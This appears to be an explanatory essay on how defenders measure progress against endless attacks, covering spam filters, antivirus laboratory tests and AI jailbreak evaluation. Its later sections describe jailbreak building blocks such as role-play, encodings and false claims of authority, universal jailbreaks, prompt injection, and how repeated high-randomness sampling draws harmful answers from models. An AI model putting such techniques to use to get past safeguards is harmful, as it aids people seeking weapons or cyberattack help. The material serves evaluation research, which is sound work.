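# How to measure defenders' progress when attacks never run out

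## What counts as progress when attacks never run out

Defenders in computer security often measure their progress by the number of holes they have closed, which works when the supply of holes is limited. But email providers that filter spam, antivirus companies that block malicious programs, websites that use puzzles to keep out automated sign-ups, and AI companies that train their models to refuse dangerous requests all face attackers who can produce a new attack soon after an old one stops working. These long-running contests have a *non-depleting attack space*, a set of possible attacks so large that fixing the ones found does not noticeably reduce the number left.

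Defenders can make progress even if some attacks still work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its staff pose as attackers and try to get past the safeguards on AI models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they succeeded against every system they tested, so counting successes shows no progress. But the time an expert needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

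### Holes that run out, and holes that don't

Engineers who test ordinary software have a theory of how fast it improves. Each bug has its own rate r of causing a failure, and the chance that it survives t random tests is e^(−rt), so testing tends to remove frequent bugs before rare ones. In large systems, the failure rate of the whole program falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code and the scope of the testing. This is much slower than exponential decline. Adams first measured the slower decline in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and Brady, Anderson and Ball explained it in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*.

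Their proof borrows from thermodynamics, but there is a shorter derivation. In a well-tested program, the density of bugs with rate r is about k/r, so each tenfold range of rates contains roughly the same number of bugs. Each surviving bug adds r to the program's failure rate, so the total failure rate after t hours of testing is the integral of r × (k/r) × e^(−rt) over all rates. The r cancels, and the integral is k/t. As a rule of thumb, to get software that runs 10,000 hours between failures, expect to test it for at least 10,000 hours. That is slow, but each hour of testing lowers the expected failure rate by an amount the engineer can calculate.

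Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, says the result holds only if there are enough bugs to do statistics, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson also gives an extreme case in which fixing bugs barely helps. A program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find, so somebody probing the program will find a bug about every thousand hours. If the defender tests for a million hours and fixes the thousand or so bugs that turn up, about 999,000 remain, and the time an attacker needs to find one rises only from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

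There is an old dispute over whether vulnerabilities in real software are, in the security writer Bruce Schneier's terms, sparse or dense. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, explained that the answer matters because removing one hole of six is a real improvement, while removing one of six thousand has no detectable value. He thought vulnerabilities were sparse enough for the US government to buy every one on the market and publish them all. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) takes a middle position, arguing that researchers can clean up a single product, such as the Chrome browser, while the world's programmers add new holes elsewhere. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

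Evidence that a program's vulnerabilities are running out would be that the same search effort finds fewer of them over time. The most confident recent claim that they can run out is in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, about the Firefox browser. Mozilla's engineers searched the code with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release. "The defects are finite," they wrote. They may be right, but the 271 fixes don't establish it. An earlier scan with a weaker model had led to 22 fixes, so the count rose because the search improved.

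Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model past its safeguards, are a much clearer case. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, encodings and false claims of authority. Even with restrictions on how they combine, these yield more than a hundred million distinct variants. AI companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying trick still works, and an attacker can build it into a new prompt.

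They then tried 1,000 random variants on Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Of these, 63 were universal jailbreaks, prompt techniques that each worked on many different harmful requests. If the sample was representative, several million more would work too, so blocking those 63 would make little difference. But the same kind of search found no universal jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders can therefore make progress by reducing the proportion of attacks that work, even though they can't reduce the total number of possible attacks.

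Some defenders now say they don't expect to finish. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI on prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides commands in a web page for an AI agent to read. OpenAI compared it to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The four contests

In spam, the attackers are people who send unwanted email in bulk, and the defenders are email providers and filter makers. A filter maker would count a message that reaches the inbox as a success for the attacker, but the sender also needs somebody to open it and buy something or fall for the fraud.

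**Malware.** Attackers write or distribute malicious programs, which antivirus companies and operating system makers try to recognise and stop. An attack succeeds when the program runs on a victim's machine. The attackers make money later, for instance by selling access to infected machines, reportedly for $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries.

**CAPTCHAs.** A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and websites use it to limit automated sign-ups. Attackers want accounts in bulk, often to send spam, and they succeed when a correct answer lets a sign-up through. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues point out in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that this reverses the usual roles. Spammers and malware authors generate new instances that defenders have the harder job of recognising, whereas with CAPTCHAs the website generates the instances and the attacker's software has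 to recognise them. Attackers got round this by paying people to solve the puzzles.

A **jailbreak** succeeds when a model gives an answer its safeguards should have stopped, such as usable help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The attackers range from hobbyists to criminals and would-be terrorists, and the defender is usually the company that runs the model. Much of what outsiders know comes from *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

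### The attacker's accounts

Most people who neglect most security precautions get through the year unharmed. This is hard to reconcile with the traditional view that a determined attacker will try everything, so the defender must block everything. As Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, that view implies that an incomplete defence is worth no more than none, so almost every security measure has zero marginal benefit. In a non-depleting attack space, these defenders can't even list every attack, so on the traditional view none of them can make progress.

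Herley addresses this problem by noting that most attackers on the internet want money, so their average gain has to exceed their average cost across all attempts, including those that fail. These costs are too large to ignore. If spam cost nothing to send, there would be far more of it, enough to drown out all other traffic.

The attacker's accounts fit on one line:

profit = n(pV − c) − F

Here n is the number of attempts, p the probability that an attempt succeeds, and V the value of a success. The attacker pays the *fixed cost* F once, to find or build the attack, and the *marginal cost* c on every attempt. The *cost per success* is total spending divided by the number of successes, or c/p + F/(np). The attacker reaches the *break-even point* when this equals V.

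A hypothetical spammer shows how the formula works. She pays $1,000 for software and a list of addresses, then another $1,000 to send 10 million messages at a hundredth of a cent each. Without a filter, one message in 100,000 leads to a sale, and each sale earns her $50. Then the email providers install a filter that catches some share of her messages, regardless of the recipient.

| Share caught | Messages delivered | Sales | Cost per sale | Profit | Mailing needed to break even |
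|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 100 | $20 | $3,000 | 2.5 million |
| 60% | 4 million | 40 | $50 | $0 | 10 million |
| 70% | 3 million | 30 | $67 | −$500 | 20 million |
| 80% | 2 million | 20 | $100 | −$1,000 | no size is enough |
| 90% | 1 million | 10 | $200 | −$1,500 | no size is enough |

The filter has turned the spammer's $3,000 profit into a $500 loss, even though it misses three messages in ten and three million people still get her mail. That miss rate would make it a bad filter by any ordinary standard.

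But she can respond by sending more. When the filter blocks 70% of her messages, each one she sends still brings in slightly more than it costs, so she can spread the fixed cost over a larger mailing. If she sends 40 million messages, 12 million arrive and she makes $1,000. That is more delivered spam than before the filter existed, but her business is much less profitable, because the same mailing would have earned her $15,000 without the filter. At 80%, the margin on each message disappears, and from there on sending more cannot help her.

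The other terms matter as much as p. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example in which c is the limit. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The attack therefore makes sense against one victim but loses money when tried on everybody. V can also be the limit. Herley notes that stolen bank passwords seem to sell for a tiny fraction of the balances behind them. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs accomplices to pass the money on irreversibly, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers.

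*Attacker economics* means what attackers spend, how often they succeed and what a success is worth to them, taken together. A shift in attacker economics is a lasting change in p, V, c or F that makes some group of attackers stop, shrink or move. A filter update that spammers get round within a week doesn't count, because the change must last. It need only affect some group because attackers differ, and a change that drives out amateurs may leave a well-funded team untouched. Whether making attackers move counts as progress is debatable. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker who fails against one AI model could shop around for a weaker one. The first company has then made progress but the public may have made none, so the answer depends on whose progress one is measuring.

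The formula fits some attackers badly. Herley restricts the argument to people who want money, and someone who wants a jailbroken model's help with a weapon is not seeking profit. V can still stand for the most such a person would spend on a success, but it can't be worked out from market prices and may be very high. The attacker is then limited by budget and skill, and a defence works by making each success require more money or skill than the attacker has.

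### What a good measure has to do

This suggests that a good measure of defenders' progress should change when p, V, c or F changes, but not when only the traffic, the publicity or the test set changes.

The invented spammer's delivered spam went up while her business got worse, which shows how traffic can mislead. Publicity also distorts any count of reported breaks, since a well-advertised prize draws more people to try, and more of them succeed, even though the system is as strong as before. The choice of test set matters too. Researchers usually score jailbreaks by *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets the forbidden output. Replacing easy requests with hard ones lowers the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

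A measure can also fail by staying the same when it should change. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models score 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

People who work on these contests have settled on three kinds of measure, and their preference depends a good deal on their profession.

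Filter makers and AI benchmark designers count what gets through. They estimate p with detection rates (the share of bad items a filter catches) and attack success rates. The programmer Paul Graham made an early economic case for this approach in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002). He reasoned that a filter that stops 95% of spam cuts spammers' revenue by a factor of 20, and one that stops 99.5% cuts it by a factor of 200. One spammer charged $22,000 for a mailing to 250 million addresses; if filters cut the response a hundredfold, the mailing would be worth $220. Graham also saw that the detection rate can mislead, because as few as 15 people in a million reply to spam. If those 15 happen to be the ones without a working filter, the detection rate can climb to 99% while the spammer's p, counted in sales, stays the same.

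Security economists prefer to measure the cost per success, which combines p, c and F. Incentives are becoming as important as technical design in their field, according to Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security*. Cryptographers have long used a similar measure, the *work factor*, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply it to AI models. Mozilla's engineers say that before 2026 they had given up on eliminating exploits and tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Cost per success leaves out V, however. A cost of $1,000 would deter an attacker who would earn $500 from a break, but not one who would earn $50,000.

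Researchers of criminal markets try to observe attackers' income directly. One team infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and counted 28 sales from almost 350 million emails, according to Schneier in *The Economics of Spam*. Income reflects n, p and V together, and subtracting the attacker's costs gives the profit. But income is by far the hardest of the three measures to obtain, and an attacker who isn't in it for money leaves no income to observe.

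The camps are only loosely separated. Kanich, Levchenko and Savage worked on both the CAPTCHA study, which is about prices, and a study of spammers' revenue that Herley cites.

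## Spam and malware filters, judged by what gets through

An email provider already runs every incoming message through its filter, so counting what the filter does takes almost no extra work. Filter makers mostly pair the detection rate with the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that a filter wrongly blocks. Security companies also publish the *spam share*, the percentage of all email sent that is spam. Spam share describes the traffic rather than any particular filter, but people often quote it as a sign of how well defenders are doing against spammers.

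The best thing about the two filter rates is how quickly they can be measured. *Spamscatter* followed the links in a large feed of spam and found that more than half the campaigns lasted less than 12 hours. If a spammer finds a wording that gets through, the provider can see its detection rate drop the same day and retrain the filter. Nobody could work out the spammer's costs or income that quickly. The rates are also close to what users care about, which is how much junk reaches them and how much real mail goes missing.

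Detection rates also affect the spammer's costs, for the reason Graham gave. Raising the rate by one point, from 98% to 99%, halves the spam that gets through and so doubles the spammer's cost per delivered message. A detection rate measured on live traffic is therefore a quick and fairly direct way to estimate how much the filter raises the spammer's costs.

Providers can't use a filter to count the bad messages it missed, because the filter would have caught any it could recognise. They have to estimate the number from users' complaints and from samples that people check by hand.

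### Gmail's 99.9%

According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day. Google has used the 99.9% figure for years, and we can't learn much about spammers from it.

A filter's block rate doesn't account for volume. Google reported a 10% jump in spam and phishing before one holiday season, according to Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*. Gmail normally blocked about 15 billion such messages a day, and Google still gave the block rate as 99.9%. If the rate was exactly 99.9% throughout, about 15 million messages a day reached users in normal times and about 16.5 million during the surge, an increase of 1.5 million a day with no change in the block rate.

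Google's figure of "more than 99.9%" is also only a minimum. If its filter went from blocking 99.9% of spam to blocking 99.99%, it would let through one spam message in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand. Each delivered message would then cost spammers ten times as much, but Google's claim could stay the same.

It's also unclear whether the figure has always meant the same thing. In 2015 Google announced that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. Van Allen (2015) reported this under the headline *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, which turned the first number into a block rate. An inbox with 0.1% spam implies a 99.9% block rate only if half of incoming mail is spam. If 80% is spam, the filter can miss only one spam message in 4,000 to keep the inbox at 0.1%.

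In 2019 Google said new machine-learning software was blocking 100 million more spam messages a day (CircleID, *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI*, 2019). Two years earlier, Google's Zand and Eranti had put total spam at over 10 million messages a minute, about the same as now (*Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats*, 2017). If Gmail had already been blocking 99.9% of that, only about 14 million spam messages a day were reaching inboxes, and the new software couldn't have found 100 million among them. Either the earlier block rate was closer to 99.3%, or the extra 100 million included messages other than spam that used to reach inboxes.

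### Antivirus tests

Independent laboratories get round the problem of unknown misses by supplying the malware themselves. For AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), a testing laboratory tried 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. Each product first scanned the files. The testers then ran whatever the scan had not recognised, and counted a miss if the product failed to prevent or undo all the changes the file made. They also gave each product a set of clean files to see how many it would wrongly flag. These are seven of the twenty:

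| Product | Recognised in online scan | Stopped in the end | Missed, of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 99.1% | 99.98% | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 97.8% | 99.97% | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Fortect | 99.1% | 99.95% | 5 | 10 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 99.93% | 7 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 98.3% | 99.59% | 41 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 88.2% | 99.17% | 83 | 54 | Tested |
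| Trend Micro | 93.4% | 99.09% | 91 | 8 | Tested |

The protection rates are all within one percentage point of each other, which makes the products look much more alike than they are. Trend Micro missed 91 files and F-Secure missed 2. Somebody sending out files like these would succeed once in 110 attempts against Trend Micro and once in 5,000 against F-Secure.

F-Secure tied for the best protection rate but didn't get the top award because it raised 19 false alarms. The laboratory allows ten before it marks a product down. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that a high malware score is "effortless" for a company that doesn't mind flagging harmless software. Fortect and F-Secure may show this on a small scale. They use the same third-party detection engine and recognised the same share of files in the scan, but F-Secure went on to miss three fewer files and raised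 nine more false alarms. A gap of three files in 10,000 could easily be chance. A company can also have many false alarms and many misses, as Panda did.

False-alarm counts depend heavily on which clean files the laboratory picks. In March and April 2026, AV-TEST, another laboratory, tested 14 products on more than 1.5 million harmless applications. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that 13 of them got full marks for raising hardly any false alarms. One of the 13 was Malwarebytes Premium 5.5, the same version that raised 23 false alarms at AV-Comparatives that spring.

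Comparing one year with the next is harder still. In AV-TEST's spring 2025 test, 13 of 15 products stopped every sample, according to AV-TEST's *More cybersecurity for Windows 11 systems*. A year later, only 8 of 14 did. The samples and the line-up of products had changed, and Kaspersky and Microsoft each lost their perfect score through one minor error in one month, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that antivirus software got much worse. AV-Comparatives also changed its method in 2026. It now tests slightly more than 10,000 files and throws out some that every product caught, starting with the oldest. This makes the test more useful for telling products apart but also a little harder, so a product could score worse than in 2025 without having changed.

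The age of the files is the more serious limitation, because attackers keep making new malware. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, so the makers had about a month to learn to recognise each file. A malware author can test a new program against the popular products before releasing it, and keep altering it until none of them blocks it. AV-TEST partly addresses this by including about 500 attacks with brand-new malware, but somebody has already found those attacks too. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) warns that a score of 100% only means a product blocked all the samples in that test.

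Some defences work by making those alterations harder, and a protection rate can miss their value. Many products keep some of their detection rules on the maker's servers. As AV-Comparatives explains, this prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. It should also increase the upfront work of developing an attack. But two products that stop the same 9,995 files get the same score, even if an attacker needs an afternoon to get round one and a month to get round the other.

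### When most alarms are false

A false-positive rate matters more when bad items are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how well systems can detect computer intruders. Almost all activity on a computer network is innocent, so even a very low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are intrusions. Overlooking how rare intrusions are is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

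The arithmetic is simple. Let b be the share of items that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

In 2015, Google gave 0.05% as the upper limit on Gmail's false-positive rate. At that rate, a filter that catches all spam and handles 10 million emails, half of them spam, would catch 5 million spam messages and wrongly flag 2,500 good ones. More than 99.9% of the messages it flags would be spam, so the provider could move them to the spam folder without anyone checking them.

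Suppose an AI company runs an equally accurate filter on 10 million chats, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches all 100 but also flags about 5,000 harmless chats, so only about 2% of the alarms are real. The detection rate is already 100%, so for half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall fiftyfold, to one in 100,000.

If the company has enough staff to review only 500 of the 5,100 flagged chats, they will find about ten of the 100 harmful ones. Nine in ten attackers are not stopped, even though the filter's detection rate is still 100%. The company could instead block every flagged chat automatically, which would stop all 100 attackers but also block 5,000 innocent users. AI developers have to measure these wrongful refusals separately.

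Company networks have the same problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting before responding as a compromise. Another option is to add a second, more careful check. If that check catches all the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones the first filter passed on, 50 false alarms remain beside the 100 real ones, so two thirds of the alarms are real. But this only works if the two checks don't tend to make the same mistakes, and they may well flag the same harmless chats.

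A detection rate should be reported with a false-positive rate, and interpreting the two requires an estimate of how rare the attacks are. For spam, the share of email that is spam provides that estimate.

### Whose email is half spam?

Commonly quoted figures suggest a long decline in spam's share of email. Industry estimates for 2006 put spam at over 80% of all internet email, up to 85 billion messages a day, according to Anderson and colleagues. The security company Kaspersky put it at 56% for 2017, as Bisson (2018) reported. For 2025, Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* gives 44.99%, down 2.28 percentage points from the year before.

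These numbers don't form one series. The 2006 figure combines estimates that other companies made by other methods. The 44.99% comes from Kaspersky's own telemetry, as Kaspersky (2026) explains, so "global traffic" means the traffic that reaches Kaspersky's products. In December 2025, Kaspersky counted 51.80% of email worldwide as spam, but only 36.49% in the Russian part of the internet. This 15-point gap, in one company's data for one month, is more than six times the fall that Kaspersky reported for the whole year. A company with customers in other countries would have published a different number and perhaps a different trend.

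The count also depends on what the filter detects. Kaspersky describes scammers who put their message in a Google Forms survey and enter their victims' addresses as respondents. Google's servers then send the notifications, which look authentic to most spam filters. If a message like that also gets past Kaspersky's filter, Kaspersky presumably counts it as legitimate mail, so better evasion by spammers would lower the measured spam share.

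Even a perfect count could be misleading. Suppose people send 100 wanted messages and a spammer sends 100 spam messages, of which the filter lets 2% through. The provider then improves the filter so that only 1% gets through, and the spammer sends 200 messages to get the same two into inboxes.

| | Old filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted messages | 100 | 100 |
| Spam sent | 100 | 200 |
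| Share of spam let through | 2% | 1% |
| Spam delivered | 2 | 2 |
| Spam share | 50% | 67% |
| Spam sent per message delivered | 50 | 100 |

The spam share has risen from 50% to 67%, so a newspaper could reasonably report that the spam problem is getting worse. Users see no difference, since two spam messages arrive either way. But each delivered message now costs the spammer twice as much, which is what a defender wants. Of the measures here that a provider would normally publish, only the pass rate improves.

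Like the invented spammer with the $1,000 address list, this one will send more only while the extra messages pay for themselves. A steadily improving filter could therefore push spam share up for years and then bring it down sharply. Spam share can also fall for reasons unrelated to spammers. If the first column had 200 wanted messages instead of 100, perhaps because shops had started emailing receipts, spam share would have been 33%.

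Two of Kaspersky's other counts rose in years when the spam share fell. In 2017, the company's products detected 246 million attempts to redirect users to phishing pages, 91 million more than in 2016. In 2025, the number of malicious attachments they blocked rose by 15%, to almost 145 million. However, these totals also rise when Kaspersky gains customers.

### When better filters hide the evidence

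A defence can directly distort statistics that depend on people reporting the attacks they receive. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, asks the public and its members to forward phishing emails, and counts campaigns by distinct subject line. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) shows the number of campaigns falling from 81,710 in the third quarter to 45,355 in the fourth.

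The number of phishing campaigns reported to APWG fell by nearly half, probably mostly because email systems recognised the samples as harmful and prevented users from forwarding them. APWG doesn't estimate how much of the drop this accounts for, but the number of phishing websites fell by only 4% over the same period and rose in each month of the fourth quarter. If nearly half the campaigns had disappeared, more of the sites they lead to would probably have disappeared too. When email systems get better at spotting phishing, APWG receives fewer samples even if criminals send just as much.

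Two more changes in the same report are hard to read as gains or losses for defenders. Fraudulent emails asking companies for wire transfers rose by 136% in the quarter, according to the security company Fortra, which attributes the increase to a single gang. Four services that criminals had used heavily to make QR codes for phishing vanished from another company's detections. APWG suggests that the services may have cracked down on abuse, security companies may have got better at blocking, or the criminals may have moved on. The first two would count as progress by defenders and the third might not, but the count of detections is the same in every case.

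### The long fall in spam share

The rates are still useful. Gmail's users probably receive about 15 million junk messages a day and would receive 15 billion without the filter. Even if Google's figure is off by a factor of ten, its filter is the reason email is still usable. A laboratory test that reports false alarms as well as misses is also good evidence about which antivirus product to install this year. But the rates alone can't show whether spammers or malware authors are worse off than they were.

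One could reasonably argue that the fall in spam share from over 80% to 45% is too big to dismiss, whatever the problems with any one year's figure. Even without the 2006 estimates, something must have caused the 11-point fall in Kaspersky's numbers between 2017 and 2025.

Growth in wanted mail could explain the decline Kaspersky reported in spam's share of email, even if spam itself didn't fall. Google reported blocking about 10 million messages a minute in 2017 and gives nearly the same figure today. If worldwide spam volume was similarly flat, a rise of about 56% in wanted mail would account for the whole decline. This calculation mixes two companies' traffic, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

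But flat spam would still need explaining, because if spam were as profitable as in 2017, we would expect spammers to have sent more of it as email grew. Perhaps filters have made extra messages unprofitable. Or perhaps spammers have switched to text messages. One APWG member saw detections of fraudulent texts grow by 30 to 40% a quarter, and noted that texts bypass email filters. The first explanation would mean that spam had become less profitable, while the second could be true even if spam were as profitable as ever, provided texts were more so. Distinguishing between them requires evidence of what spammers earn, which researchers have occasionally measured.

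## Jailbreak defences, judged by attack success rate

Researchers who test an AI model's safeguards work much as antivirus laboratories do. They run their own attacks and report the share that get through as the attack success rate (ASR). In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks and found that 20 judged attacks by ASR alone.

### How to make an attack success rate

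He, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Fair ASR*. They took a public list of 200 harmful requests and chose an attack, a method for turning a plain request into prompts that the model being tested is more likely to answer. For each request, the attack could send that model up to 100 prompts, stopping at the first success. A second AI model, the *judge*, assessed whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. One attack succeeded on 183 of the 200 requests, so its attack success rate (ASR) was 91.5%.

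Attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which an attack succeeds, so a request counts as one success whether the attack needed one prompt or a hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, think the name is misleading for this reason. Some testers divide by the number of attempts instead, so it's worth checking the denominator.

Reading the requests also helps, because some may not be harmful. In a published list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the list's political category, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. Another team had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in that category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With no jailbreak, the models in that team's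 study had answered between 31% and 52% of the whole list. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends running the list without any attack first. If the "success" rate is already high, the problem is probably in the list or the judge.

### What the rate is good for

An ASR is most useful for comparing two versions of one system. Before releasing a new model, a company can test it and the old one with the same requests, attack, limit on tries and judge. A bad list of requests will distort both results in roughly the same way, so a large rise in the ASR probably means that the safeguards have got worse.

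Franco (2026) reports a regression of this kind in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack rewords each request once to make it more persuasive, without adapting to the model's replies. It succeeded on 0.42% of the requests against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against Fable 5.1. On child-safety requests, however, a different attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between the same two models.

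The comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer AI model to write the prompts against Fable 5.1. Franco treats the direction of the change as established, but not its size. Still, the two prompt-writing models were similar in size and came from the same family, so the switch is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold rise.

Large tests also reduce the effect of chance on the results. With 7,826 requests, a measured rate of 5% is accurate to within about half a percentage point. With 50 requests, which some researchers use, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%.

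Published rates can also be reproduced fairly closely when somebody rebuilds the attack carefully. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code and compared the results with the original figures. The typical gap was 5.7 percentage points. Some results were higher and some lower, so the average difference was close to zero, but the largest gaps were 16 points below the original figure and 20 points above it.

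### One try or 392

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Testers would therefore report an attack success rate of 1% if they allowed one try and 98% if they allowed 392.

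Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which the inventors of one jailbreak method reported an attack success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival method. The inventors generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and counted a success if the most harmful-looking one satisfied the judge. They generated only one answer to each request with the rival method.

Repetition can account for much of an attack's measured success, though allowing many tries is reasonable because real attackers can try again too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the list above, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. They sent each request 50 times, with the model's answers set to be very random, and got at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks the other team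 had tried on this model scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

Many of those requests were harmless, which makes the 83% less alarming, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise with 50 requests from an older list of harmful ones, leaving the model's randomness at an ordinary setting. A Llama 2 model complied with none of the requests when asked once, but when asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to a judge that looked at the content of the answers.

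The formula applies to one request at a time, and requests differ in difficulty. Three invented models, each tested on 100 requests, all have an average attack success rate of 1% on a single try.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 10% on ten requests, none on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
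| Certain on one request, none on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who allowed only one try per request would rate these models equally safe, but an attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything from the first model and only one answer from the third. For a given average success rate per try, unequal difficulty across requests always lowers the success rate over many tries, because extra tries don't help with requests that always succeed or always fail.

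Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in a real model. As they made its answers more random, the single-try ASR stayed at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings, but the ASR over 49 tries rose. Some requests had become less likely to succeed, but many that had been hopeless now had a small chance on each try, which adds up over 49 tries. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the ASR for many tries from the single-try average alone. They have to measure it, or at least know how the difficulty varies between requests.

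He et al. tested 11 attacks with the same limits on calls to the target model. Against a small Llama model, an attack in which a second AI revises the prompts had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that tries random variations. After 100 calls, the random variations were ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. They therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of success rate against number of calls. Defences should be reported the same way, because one that only delays attackers will look good at five calls and useless at 100.

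### Who decides what counts as a success?

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and had several judges score them. The simplest judge counts any answer as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. By that standard, one attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. An AI judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted only 4 successes (2.7%) for the same attack, the lowest rate of the eight. When the researchers read the attack's 50 selected answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely restated the request in English, without refusing or giving any help.

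More sophisticated judges also give different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four AI judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose chat models prompted to grade the answers. Gao reports how many of the harmful answers each judge caught and how often its harmful verdicts were correct. We can use those figures to calculate the ASR each judge would have given for the 596 answers.

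| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Right when it said "harmful" | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

These chat models are much weaker than today's best, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a good modern judge should do better. But anyone who had used the smallest one as the judge would have concluded that these attacks almost never worked.

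Gao suggests correcting a reported ASR by multiplying it by the share of "harmful" verdicts that are right. For the classifier this gives 44%, very close to the human figure. Gao notes that the correction doesn't help when a judge misses most harmful answers. It can also fail for a good defence because of a base-rate problem, also seen in intrusion detection, in which false alarms make up more of the reported ASR as the true ASR falls. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. At that rate, if a defence cut a model's true ASR from 20% to 2%, the reported ASR would fall only from about 32% to 18%, and most of the remaining "successes" would be false alarms. The real distortion is probably smaller, since a flat refusal is easy to recognise.

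Using the same judge for two systems doesn't always make the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an example where two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's errors are mostly missed harmful answers for one system and mostly flagged harmless answers for the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This weakens the case for using attack success rate to test new versions, because a new version may write in a different style and so change the judge's errors. The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from each version.

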